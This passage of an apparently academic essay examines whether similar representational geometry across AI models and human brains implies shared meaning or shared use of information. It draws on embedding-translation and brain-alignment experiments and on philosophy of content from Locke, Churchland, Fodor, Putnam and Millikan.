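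This decline is compatible with Roads and Love's result because the two studies measured different things. Roads and Love found that more accurate pairings score higher more consistently as a system grows, which can be true even if a slightly wrong pairing gets the best score. Schnaus and colleagues had also picked the best-fitting classes, so enlarging a set meant adding classes that fitted less well. More concepts make matching easier if they add distinctive relations, but near-duplicates or concepts that the two systems arrange differently can make it harder.

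In a more practical test, the researchers used a program to sort unlabelled pictures into ten groups and matched the groups' centres with the ten class names. This labelled up to 51.1 per cent of the pictures correctly, again compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The researchers still had to supply the number of classes and their names.

Some of the structure that makes matching possible may have little to do with the objects themselves. The correct pairing fitted better than shuffled ones even when the image vectors came from an untrained network or raw pixels, although the agreement was weaker. Schnaus and colleagues suggest that pictures of related things often have similar colours, such as the green landscape behind farm animals. A cow could then be identified partly by the grass around it.

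### Translating between text models

Unlike matching, which needs the same items in both spaces, translation has to work for an item with no existing partner, by computing where its partner would lie. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that a search engine can find similar passages.

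Their method, vec2vec, learns from two collections of vectors made by different models from different texts. A small network carries vectors from either model into a common space, and another carries them out into either model's own space. Training pushes these networks to meet four conditions:

- **Adversarial training:** a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it. The same contest takes place in the common space.
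- **Reconstruction:** a vector that enters the common space and returns to its own space should come back unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency:** a vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return to where it started. If *F* and *G* are the two translations, training reduces ‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖².
- **Preserved relations:** the inner products between vectors should stay the same after translation.

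None of these conditions solves the symmetry problem. In the rectangle, the left-to-right flip moves every corner onto another corner, returns it to its original position when repeated, and keeps all distances the same. The flip would meet all four conditions, so vec2vec can find the correct translation only if the real spaces lack such symmetries.

They do mostly seem to lack them. Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per model from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. They then translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether the nearest real vector in the target space belonged to the same passage. The table covers pairs of models built on different underlying networks.

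| Test texts | Number of candidates | Correct text came first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |

Some models shared an underlying network, and their vectors for the Wikipedia material matched 99 to 100 per cent of the time without translation, so the pairs in the table are the real test. On the same material, Gromov–Wasserstein and related methods matched almost no vectors correctly for these pairs, even though Jha and colleagues gave them vectors for the same texts on both sides. When one method fails, the geometry may still contain enough information for another to succeed.

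The results on medical records show that translated vectors can be similar to the correct ones on average and still fail to identify the right item. For one pair of models, the average cosine similarity was 0.82, but the correct record was the closest match only 1 per cent of the time. Its average rank was 1,414 out of 8,192. Medical records resemble one another more than Wikipedia passages do, so a translated vector can land in the right region and still be closer to hundreds of other records than to the correct one.

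Training was also unstable. Only three of 15 runs with unrelated models reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs, but a user with no paired examples would need some other way to recognise a good one. The method needs a lot of data. Accuracy for one pair of models was 81 per cent with 50,000 vectors from the source model, but only 1 per cent with 10,000.

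Jha and colleagues then tried to recover text from the translated vectors, as someone with a stolen database might. They ran an existing program that reconstructs text from vectors on 50 emails from the energy company Enron. GPT-4o then judged, yes or no, whether each reconstruction leaked any information at all about the original email. For some pairs of models, it answered yes for as many as 80 per cent of the emails. For example, an email announcing that an expense report was ready for approval became a garbled line about an upcoming expense statement. That may be a serious breach of privacy, even though the reconstruction is far from the original text.

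The models also had a great deal in common before any translation. All of them learned to place similar texts close together, and Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data. They got weaker results with the image–caption model CLIP, where accuracy ranged from 0 to 72 per cent depending on the other model and the direction of translation. When they translated another model's caption vectors into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 photographs, the right photograph was among the first 16 results for 23 per cent of captions. With CLIP's own caption vectors, the figure was 75 per cent.

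### From one person's brain to another's

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) is the closest study to the human side of the problem. It used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times per photograph. For each person, the researchers trained a separate program to turn the activity of about 85,000 voxels into a vector of 128 numbers, so that repeated viewings of the same picture gave similar vectors.

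They then looked for a rotation from one person's space to another's, using only photographs that the other person hadn't seen:

1. They grouped each person's vectors into clusters and matched the cluster centres by their distances, which is a small quadratic assignment problem.
2. They used the matched centres as landmarks to guess a partner for each vector.
3. They computed the rotation that best fitted these guesses, updated the guesses and repeated.
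4. They did this from ten random starts for each pair of people, and chose the rotations that were most consistent across the group. Going from person 1 to person 2 and then to person 3 should give the same result as going directly from 1 to 3.

The test used 515 photographs that all eight people had seen but that were not used in training. After rotation, the nearest vector in the other person's space belonged to the right photograph 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by guessing. Combining all the rotations into one common space raised this to 82 per cent. Rotations fitted with paired photographs reached 88 per cent, so most of the correspondence could be found without pairs.

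The RSA score between people averaged only 0.63, so two geometries can differ considerably and still identify individual photographs if what they share is distinctive enough.

The recordings were unusually good, and everyone's 128-number space came from the same program design and training objective. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell how much of the match comes from this shared design and how much from the brains. Using the raw recordings, reduced to fewer dimensions but not aligned, identified the right photograph less than 1 per cent of the time.

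They also translated from AI models to brains, but here they used paired photographs. The best rotation found the right photograph 29 per cent of the time, and the best regression 51 per cent. Translation between people without pairs therefore worked better than translation from these models to people with pairs. This comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, since only the brain spaces came from the same kind of program, but it is the closest to a machine communicating with a person.

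### The inverted spectrum

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Both would have learned the same colour words, so neither would notice. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum, and it is a version of the symmetry problem. If colours were evenly spaced around a circle and differed in no other way, a mirror image of the circle would preserve every similarity between them, so nobody could detect the swap from a table of similarity judgements.

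Human colour experience is less symmetrical than that. The purest yellow, for instance, is much lighter than the purest blue, so exchanging the two would change some of their similarities to other colours. Lightness therefore breaks the symmetry, as the fifth point does in the rectangle.

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita and colleagues (2023) tested whether such asymmetries are enough to match colours without labels. They compared similarity judgements from people with typical colour vision with those from the language model GPT-4. They ran the matching many times and kept the solution that best preserved the similarities between colours. Solutions that preserved these similarities well tended to match most colours correctly, and the best one aligned GPT-4's colours closely with people's. A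 version of GPT-4 that takes images did slightly worse than the one given text.

*Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), a related study by the same researchers, compared people's judgements of 93 colours. When judgements were averaged over groups of people, the method correctly matched those of people with typical colour vision with one another, but not with those of colour-blind people. This is a useful check on the method, because the matching failed where there was independent reason to expect different geometries.

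A successful match rules out swaps that would have changed the similarity judgements. It can't rule out Locke's possibility altogether, because two people could have entirely different experiences with the same relations among them. A simpler explanation for GPT-4's match, which involves no colour experience, is that human writing contains a lot of information about which colours look alike. As in the study by Du and colleagues, the comparison used the model's answers, not its activations.

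### Items without a partner

Blind matching can succeed only if the two systems share enough asymmetric structure to single out individual items, so success is stronger evidence of a common geometry than a high average score. Accuracy of 82 per cent among thousands of candidates is unlikely to be due to chance. But correctly matched items may not represent the same thing in both systems, because a match can rely on background details, such as the grass behind a cow.

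A user of blind translation also can't tell from test-set accuracy which new translations to trust. Researchers measure accuracy with an answer key, which that user wouldn't have. Checking for consistency, as Marcos-Manchón and colleagues did, helps remove bad solutions, but consistent solutions can still be wrong. If every translation into or out of one person's space includes the same left-to-right flip, all the round trips still agree.

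One-to-one matching adds a difficulty for communication, because it gives every item a partner even if the other system has nothing that corresponds. Suppose the X-ray network has a state that tracks a processing artefact of one make of scanner, and the radiologist has no such concept. The pairing with the smallest total mismatch might assign that state to a faint shadow on the lung. The mismatch for that one pair might be large enough to raise suspicion, but it would barely change a total taken over thousands of distances.

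## Whether similar geometry fixes meaning

A radiologist and an X-ray network could arrange their states in exactly the same pattern even though those states were about different things. People who expect shared geometry to carry meaning usually rely, openly or not, on this argument:

1. Two systems share a relational structure, so their states stand in the same pattern of distances.
2. A state's place in that structure fixes its content.
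3. Therefore, states in corresponding places have the same content.

Gyges writes in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that if a translation keeps all the distances between representations the same, "the meaning will also translate". Experiments only partly support the claim that AI systems and humans share this structure, and the support is stronger for broad categories than for fine distinctions. Even if the match were perfect, the argument would still assume that a representation's position relative to others determines its meaning, and no similarity score tests that assumption.

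### Concepts as regions of a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland developed a version of that claim, called state-space semantics, from the 1980s onwards. One of his examples is a simplified space with three dimensions, in which a face's position represents properties such as the width of its nose, and faces that look alike lie close together. He thought a realistic space of faces would need at least twenty dimensions. In his later work, a concept is a dense region of such a space (*Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, Blog of the APA, 2026).

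This view fits several findings in psychology. People largely agree about which things are similar, recognise a word faster after a related one, and treat some members of a category as more typical than others. The view also suggests how two people with different brains could share a concept. Churchland (2009), in *Neurosemantics*, describes the task as finding the mapping from one person's concepts to another's that preserves meaning.

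The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a related theory in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). The axes of his spaces are qualities such as hue, brightness, pitch and weight. A natural concept is a convex region, so if two shades count as red, every shade between them does too. Such regions arise if each concept has a typical example and every point belongs to the concept whose example is nearest. This would help to explain how a child can learn a colour word from a few examples.

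A position in one of Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces has meaning because he names the axes at the outset, using terms that already have meaning, such as "hue" and "weight". A neural network's axes are its neurons, which nobody has named, so a position in its space doesn't get meaning this way.

### Doing without the axes

In *Holism* (1992), the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked when two people have the same state space. They argued that the dimensions, at least, must be the same. But saying that two people's nose-width axes are the same amounts to saying that the axes have the same meaning, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

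Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that one can compare the distances between points, using a form of RSA, without identifying the axes. To test this, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Four "species" of network received the samples in different forms. Three received the measured light, encoded as 12 decimals, 96 binary digits or a set of overlapping bumps. The fourth received only each sample's number in a list that happened to group the samples by colour.

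Networks of the same species correlated above 0.87 with one another, and networks of the three light-based species correlated above 0.8 across species. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden neurons correlated at 0.93 on average when they received the same kind of input. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that their measure was a robust test of similar content.

The results for different species are weaker than they look. The decimal and bump inputs already correlated at nearly 1 before any training. Only the serial numbers were a truly different input. In the second experiment, networks trained on them correlated with light-trained networks at only about 0.3, although both had learned the same five labels. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason for the low correlation. Townsend (2023) extended their method to face-recognition networks and found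 that the relations between categories of faces can vary across networks.

Churchland nevertheless called the method "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore in 1998. That year he also wrote that a point gets its content both from its position relative to other points that have content and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. So even the best-known defender of state-space semantics no longer thought that a point's position alone fixes its content.

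Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. Each axis of a neural space is a neuron, while each axis of a semantic space is a property, and a position on that axis is the degree to which the thinker takes something to have the property. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but a further argument is needed to show that those states are about similar things.

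That argument is easy to make for the colour networks, because they all learned to attach the same labels to the same samples. But then the samples and labels justify the claim about content, and the distances are only consistent with it.

Fodor and Lepore also challenged Churchland to explain where the axes get their meaning. If "red" gets its meaning from its position in another space, then the axes of that space need the same explanation. If it gets its meaning from being caused by red things, then perhaps "dog" gets its meaning from being caused by dogs, and the space isn't needed to explain what "dog" means.

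### Meaning and mere belief

Fodor and Lepore raise a second objection, which would apply even if everybody agreed about the axes. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska has a relation that mine lacks, yet we surely mean the same state. Philosophers call such beliefs collateral information. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* links the problem to individual histories, since two people may have learned about the world in entirely different ways. If a concept's position in the space fixes its meaning, somebody has to say which relations belong to the meaning and which are just beliefs, and Fodor and Lepore doubt that anyone can.

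Leaving out relations can also mislead. Churchland suggested comparing two spaces of different sizes within the part they share. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match perfectly on the three shared dimensions, even though one person has a very strange idea of rocks.

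Laakso and Cottrell's measure handles this case better because it uses each system's full distances. Suppose the three shared coordinates are (5, 3, 5) for a rock, (5, 3, 4) for a brick and (4, 3, 3) for a turtle. The rock is then 1 unit from the brick and 2.2 from the turtle. Adding a fourth axis for animacy, with 6 for the rock, 0 for the brick and 5 for the turtle, changes these distances to 6.1 and 2.4. The turtle is now the rock's nearest neighbour, so the score would fall. However, the measure also counts the belief about Guadalajara.

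A defender can answer that one belief about Guadalajara hardly changes the concept of Nebraska, and that communication needs only similar concepts, not identical ones. Fodor and Lepore reply that things are always similar in some respect, and that the respect matters. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Similarity also weakens over several steps. A cat is like a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard is like an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat is not much like an explosion. A machine's message takes such steps, from the machine's state to the nearest word and from that word to the reader's understanding of it.

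Fodor and Lepore are right about the risk, but they ask too much if they require identical concepts for communication, since people communicate despite the differences that Marti and colleagues found. Similarity is enough for the radiologist if it holds in the respect her decision depends on. A chest drain and a feeding tube both appear on an X-ray as long thin lines, but only the drain shows that somebody has already treated the lung.

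### Structure without reference

Even if two systems share exactly the same structure, that structure can fit many different sets of things in the world. This problem is more basic than the objections so far, which concern how to compare two structures.

The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members can have any structure if we may choose the relation freely. He was objecting to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that our knowledge of the physical world is mostly knowledge of its structure. For example, a mouse, a dog and an elephant are ordered by size. We can give a spoon, the Moon and the city of Paris the same structure by defining a relation that holds from the spoon to the Moon, from the spoon to Paris and from the Moon to Paris, and in no other case. So we learn almost nothing from the claim that the world has a certain structure until somebody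 specifies the relation.

Two latent geometries can still be meaningfully compared despite Newman's point, because researchers choose the distance formula beforehand and apply it to both systems, so the geometries can fail to match, and often do. But his point does affect the further claim that a geometry mirrors the world. Closeness in a latent space might stand for looking alike, occurring together or having the same use. For example, "mountain" and "trail" lie close together in a language model although they look nothing alike.

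Hilary Putnam gave a version of this argument for language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He showed that one can change what every word refers to without changing which sentences are true. A small world with a dog called Rex, a cat called Tom and a truck called Bertha can illustrate this.

| Words | Ordinary reading | Reassigned reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "Tom" | the cat | the truck |
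| "Bertha" | the truck | the dog |
| "barks" is true of | the dog | the cat |
| "is heavier than" gives the order | truck, dog, cat | dog, cat, truck |

"Rex barks" is true on both readings, because on the second "Rex" refers to the cat and "barks" is true of the cat. "Bertha is heavier than Rex" is also true on both, and "Tom barks" is false on both. The same method works for any number of objects and sentences. Unlike the flipped rectangle, it doesn't require symmetry, because the relations change along with the names.

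Blind matching can't settle what states refer to. If it works, it shows which states of two systems correspond, but the match would be just as good if each pair of corresponding states referred to something else.

The reassigned reading is absurd, and most people would say this is because the dog, not the cat, led people to use the name "Rex". Putnam objected that the words in "names refer to what causes their use" can be reassigned too. Defenders of causal theories reply that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, whether or not anybody describes it. That seems a good reply, but it relies on causal connections rather than structure.

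Putnam had already used his best-known example to argue that causes matter to what a word refers to. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, the thoughts of a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth about "water" would have been internally identical. Yet Putnam argued that the man on Earth was talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ, even though the structure of their thoughts matched perfectly.

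The same could happen to two X-ray networks. Suppose two hospitals had, by coincidence, identical training images, but a bright line in them was a chest drain at the first hospital and a monitor wire at the second. If each hospital trained a network from the same random start, the two networks would have identical weights and a similarity score of 1. The message "this flag depends on the drain" would be true of the first hospital's network and false of the second's.

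Some philosophers answer that the two men on Earth and Twin Earth still share something, called narrow content, which explains why both go to the tap when they are thirsty. Structure might fix narrow content even if it can't fix reference. If the two networks conveyed only narrow content, their message would have to be something like "a thin bright line of this shape". That message would be true in both hospitals, but the radiologist would still have to find out what the line was.

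### A dog, or a horse in poor light

If causes decide what a state refers to, the simplest theory is that a state means whatever sets it off. Fodor also objected to this, and *The Concept of Representation in ML*, by Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren, applies his objection to AI models. Suppose that dogs set off a certain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes does too. On the simple theory, the state means "dog or horse in poor light", so it was right about the horse, and by the same reasoning no state could ever be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The simple theory also leaves open which part of the causal chain the state refers to, because the state depends on the light the dog reflects and the image in the eye as well as on the dog.

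We can't determine from more similarity data whether a state means "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light". Each input produces the same vector whichever reading is correct, so the distances between vectors are the same too.

Suppose a state in the X-ray network activates for chest drains and sometimes for monitor wires. If it represents a drain, its responses to wires are errors, but if it represents a thin bright line, both responses are correct. The choice matters in practice because a radiologist told that the network detected "a drain" will look for errors in a different place from one told that it detected "a thin bright line".

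The disjunction problem seems different from the finding by Gröger and colleagues that chance raises the similarity scores of larger models, though Landau and Keren see that finding as a concrete case of it. Shuffling the captions shows how much of a score is due to chance, but it can't remove the connection between the horse and the state, because the horse really does cause the state.

Fodor's own solution was that one connection depends on the other. Horses in poor light set off the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, horses would stop too, but dogs could still set it off even if horses didn't. Critics have asked what makes the dependence run in that direction. Other philosophers try to explain the state's meaning by how it came about or what it is for.

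### Repair by causal history

Ramidi and Scharp attribute both the shared geometry and its meaning to a common history. For example, one person might photograph a dog while another describes it. An image model later learns which pixels occur together, and a language model learns which words do. Both patterns trace back to the same dog through the people who saw it. On this account, the models' geometries are alike because both reflect patterns in human experience, and the models' states are about dogs because dogs helped produce the data.

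This account handles Twin Earth well. The texts about water trace back to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so the word "water" refers to different liquids even if the texts are the same. The account also allows for words that refer to nothing, such as "dragon". The word lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English, and its Portuguese counterpart has much the same neighbours, although no dragon ever caused anybody to write about one. Ramidi and Scharp require only that such a word belong to a system that has the right kind of history as a whole.

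Ramidi and Scharp also use the dragon example against the Platonic reading. If models of different languages agree about dragons, their agreement can't always come from the structure of reality. Some ordinary descriptions also don't pick out anything independent of us. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same bowl of water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Ramidi and Scharp also borrow the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue". In their version, a thing is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, so the data alone don't show which category is more basic.

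These arguments count against the claim that models are uncovering the fundamental structure of reality, but it is less clear that anyone needs to defend that claim. Gyges reports that one of the Platonic paper's authors meant the name as an allusion to Plato's cave, not as an endorsement of his whole theory. Landau and Keren also allow a modest reading, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, but they point out that the paper's comparison to a realist view of scientific progress invites the stronger reading.

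The disjunction problem is harder for Ramidi and Scharp. Some people must have written "dog" after glimpsing a horse in poor light, so such horses are also part of the history. Ramidi and Scharp require that things take part in the process "in the right way", and that phrase has to exclude the horses, but they offer their theory as a sketch and don't explain the phrase.

### Repair by function

Teleosemantics uses function to narrow down which causes determine what a state means. Ruth Millikan, who published the classic version in 1984, held that a state represents what it has the function of responding to, and that its function comes from the history that preserved it. The usual example is a frog, which snaps at small dark moving things, including pellets that an experimenter throws. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food. On this theory, the state that triggers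 the tongue therefore means food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

An objection from Donald Davidson seems to count against applying this to AI. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing "Swampman", an exact copy of a living man. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on the classic theory none of his thoughts are about anything. Language models have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren turn to Nicholas Shea, who accepts in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. But he argues that they acquire functions, and with them content, once Swampman acts, gets feedback and keeps the habits that work. Learning and design can give states functions as evolution does, and both shape neural networks extensively.

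In the X-ray network, training kept the state that responds to drains because it helped the later layers give the right label, "collapsed lung". The state is therefore no accident, but its meaning is still open to two readings. It means "drain" if content depends on what the state responds to, but "collapsed lung" if, as Millikan's theory suggests, content depends on the condition that made the later layers succeed. If a patient's lung has recovered but the drain is still in place, the state is correct on the first reading and the later layers misuse it, whereas on the second reading the state itself is false.

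Language models raise a similar difficulty on a larger scale. Their first stage of training rewards predicting the next word correctly, so their states may have only the function of tracking text. But tracking the facts is often the best way to predict what people will write. Later training, in which people reward answers for being true or useful, gives some states a clearer function of tracking the world. The right description probably varies from state to state.

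Landau and Keren conclude that comparing geometries without reference to any task can't show what a model represents. A researcher would have to identify the states that carry content, show how they contribute to the model's successes and failures, and trace how later parts of the model use them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière set similar requirements for any theory of content for neural networks. Such a theory should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how errors are possible, identify which internal states carry the content, and help predict what happens when someone changes those states.

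### The octopus on the cable

If content needs a causal or functional link to the world, a system that has only processed text is a hard case. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described such a system in a 2020 thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and eventually learns to imitate either of them convincingly, although it has never seen anything on land. One day an islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't understand them because it knows only how words go together, not what coconuts or catapults are.

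The philosopher Anders Søgaard replied that words occur together because the things they describe occur together in the world. Someone who describes a hiking trip, for example, will probably mention mountains, trails and camping. As Ramidi and Scharp report, he also pointed to experiments in which a simple map from a language model's word vectors to an image model's vectors was fitted on a few known pairs and worked for new ones. Ramidi and Scharp add that the octopus, if given a camera, could build a space of images and search for a transformation between that space and the islanders' words. It could then produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one.

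The procedure is possible in principle, but blind matching has worked reliably only for small or favourable sets of concepts, or between very similar spaces. An underwater camera would also record a different selection of things. The octopus might learn "rope", "storm" and "fish" correctly and still match "coconut" with a sea urchin, which is also round, hard-shelled and edible inside.

Bender and Koller's claim was about learning from text alone, so adding a camera also changes the question by supplying the contact with the world that they thought necessary. Søgaard's evidence shows that text contains enough structure for a little of this contact to establish much of the reference. That is an important result, but it does not show that structure can supply reference without any outside contact.

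Another defence of the octopus is that its "coconut" may refer to coconuts because it got the word from islanders who have handled them. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he used it as part of a community in which some people can tell. But Putnam meant to use the word as the experts do, and he could have asked one to point out an elm. He also doubted that a machine which only exchanged sentences would refer to anything.

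Competence and reference are separate questions. The catapult example was meant to expose a lack of competence, but text-trained models have done better at such tasks than the story suggests. Gyges cites a 2023 test in which GPT-4 gave a coherent answer about how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. That counts against the prediction that a system trained on text must fail at new physical problems. It does not settle whether the system's word "egg" refers to eggs, because the advice would use the same words under the reassigned readings that Putnam described.

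### How much structure can do

Twin Earth is a counterexample to the claim that structure is all there is to content, at least if content includes reference. A defender could restrict the claim to narrow content, which depends only on internal states, but the radiologist can't learn from narrow content whether she is dealing with a drain or a wire.

The weaker claim that structure is part of what gives a state its content is easier to defend. Churchland's own 1998 formula makes this claim, and Shea defends a more precise version. On his view, a correspondence between a system's states and the world helps to fix content only if the system uses the relations among those states and the correspondence explains why the system succeeds. His main example is the rat, whose brain has cells that respond to particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat seems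 to use those links to plan a route. Requiring that the system use the relations also answers Newman's objection, because the system doesn't use a relation that someone defines after the fact, like the one between the spoon and the Moon. But it may not use the distance that a researcher computes between two vectors either.

Similar structure can also serve simply as evidence of shared content. If two systems learned from the same world, matching positions make it more likely that two states share a content. How much more likely depends on how often states with different contents would also match. Suppose that, before we look at the geometry, two states are equally likely to share a content or not, and that states with the same content match 90 per cent of the time. If states with different contents match 60 per cent of the time, because the things they stand for usually occur together, a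 match raises the probability of shared content only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. If they match just 5 per cent of the time, it rises to about 95 per cent.

Drains and treated lungs belong to the first kind of case. They appear in the same X-rays, so their states will have nearly the same neighbours. To tell which one a state represents, a researcher needs X-rays that show one without the other, such as one of a recovered lung with the drain still in place, and needs to see how the network uses the state when it classifies them.

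## Whether similar geometry means the information is used in the same way

A system uses a piece of information for some behaviour if changing only that information inside the system would change the behaviour. Functional theories of content depend on this kind of use, called causal use. A similarity score measures only what a system's states contain.

Suppose an X-ray network and a radiologist both register whether each image shows a chest drain and whether it shows the edge of a collapsed lung. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, each image becomes a point such as (1, 1), and the two geometries are identical. To decide whether a lung is collapsed, the network applies the weights (1, 0), so only the drain affects its answer, while the radiologist in effect applies (0, 1). They give the same answer for treated patients whose lungs are still collapsed, at (1, 1), and for healthy people, at (0, 0).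 But the network misses the collapse in an untreated patient, at (0, 1). No score computed from the points could have predicted this error, because the network and the radiologist differ only in the weights they apply to those points.

### Different features with the same geometry

The two systems in this example at least register the same facts. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed that a high RSA score doesn't guarantee even that. They trained one copy of the image recogniser VGG-16 on small photographs from ten classes, and a second copy on the same photographs with one pixel changed in each, at a position that revealed the class. The second network learned to rely on that pixel alone, classifying perfectly with it and performing near chance without it.

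The researchers chose the ten positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between classes in the normal network. If cats were close to dogs in that network, the cat pixel went close to the dog pixel. On photographs with these pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained ones. Other networks learned from pixels placed so that their distances were either unrelated to those in the normal network or reversed. These networks classified just as well, but their RSA scores were much lower. Dujmović and colleagues call the high score a mimic effect.

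They found the same effect with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, using a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' geometry as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

Nobody normally arranges pixels to imitate a brain, so the researchers ran another experiment in which they positioned the pixels without brain data. They followed the ordinary hierarchy of categories, placing pixels for living things near the bottom of the picture, those for lifeless things near the top, and those for faces close together. The resulting network matched human brain recordings as well as a normally trained one, while a network with randomly placed pixels matched them much less well. Many real features follow the same hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in colour and texture as well as in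 shape, so a network that relied only on texture could match a brain that relied on shape.

These experiments show that a mimic effect can happen with realistic data, but not how often it has happened. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether such features explain published results. They don't object to RSA itself, which works well for testing a specific hypothesis, such as whether brightness explains a region's geometry. Grujičić also argues that RSA leaves open which mechanism produced a geometry, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) extend the concern to brain scores in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*.

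### The same function with different geometries

Networks can also produce the same outputs with different geometry, as Davari and colleagues showed by retraining a network to change its CKA scores but keep its outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved how much the geometry can vary in networks with two linear layers. Such a network turns an input *x* into a hidden vector *h* = *W*₁*x* and then into an output *W*₂*h*. The second layer's weights can undo any rotation or invertible stretch of the hidden vectors, so the output can stay the same even though stretching changes the distances between them. If the inputs also contain information that the task doesn't need, the geometry can vary even more. Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a network that places items in a hierarchy of categories. They chose weights that arranged the hidden vectors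 in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answers. Conversely, changing *W*₂ while keeping *W*₁ changes the function but not the geometry of the hidden layer, as in the example of the drain and the lung.

This raises the question of why trained networks ever resemble one another. One possible reason is noise in the weights. Take the simplest case, a network with one hidden neuron that has to return its input unchanged, so that *w*₁*w*₂ = 1. Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) work perfectly. If each weight varies randomly with a small variance σ², the average squared error for an input of 1 is about

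σ²(*w*₁² + *w*₂²),

which is 2σ² for the first pair and about 100σ² for the second. In larger networks, the same trade-off affects the whole geometry. Braun and colleagues prove that all the solutions that best withstand noise in the weights share one geometry, apart from rotations and reflections, and that the task determines it. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect, and neither does a requirement to perform well on new data.

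Connections in the brain are noisy, and common training methods tend to favour small weights, so both kinds of system may be under some pressure towards robust solutions. Similar geometry would then be evidence that two systems had solved a similar task robustly. But Braun and colleagues warn against assuming that this tendency holds without a reason. When they simulated networks without this pressure, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably even between networks with the same function.

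The proof covers only linear networks, but an experiment suggests that the hidden activations of nonlinear networks can also change without changing the networks' predictions. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, laid out as a grid, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted label stayed the same for every image in the training set.

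*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to contradict half of this by concluding that high representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. In its experiments, as representational similarity approached 1, the probability that the accuracy ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. The two results are compatible if "function" means what a later layer could do with a representation in this paper, and what a later layer actually does with it in the other result. If two spaces match up to a rotation, any later layer that works for one will work for the other once its weights are rotated too. But the match doesn't guarantee that both systems have such a layer, and in the lung example the network doesn't use its information about the lung's edge, although the radiologist could.

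### New inputs, and inputs that divide the candidates

Comparing the systems on inputs that separate the features in question can expose a mimic effect. When Dujmović and colleagues removed the telltale pixels from the test photographs, all the pixel-based networks had low RSA scores with the normal network, including the one that had scored near the maximum.

They explain the change using objects with only two features. One system compares objects by the straight-line distance between them, the other by the angle between their directions from the origin. The numbers here are invented, but the categories are theirs.

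| Pair | Positions | Distance | Cosine of the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird and bicycle | (1, 5) and (5, 1) | 5.7 | 0.38 |
| dog and aeroplane | (1, 1) and (5, 5) | 5.7 | 1 |

Both systems separate birds from bicycles, so their geometries agree for those categories. The first system also separates dogs from aeroplanes, but the second can't, because its representations of the two lie in the same direction.

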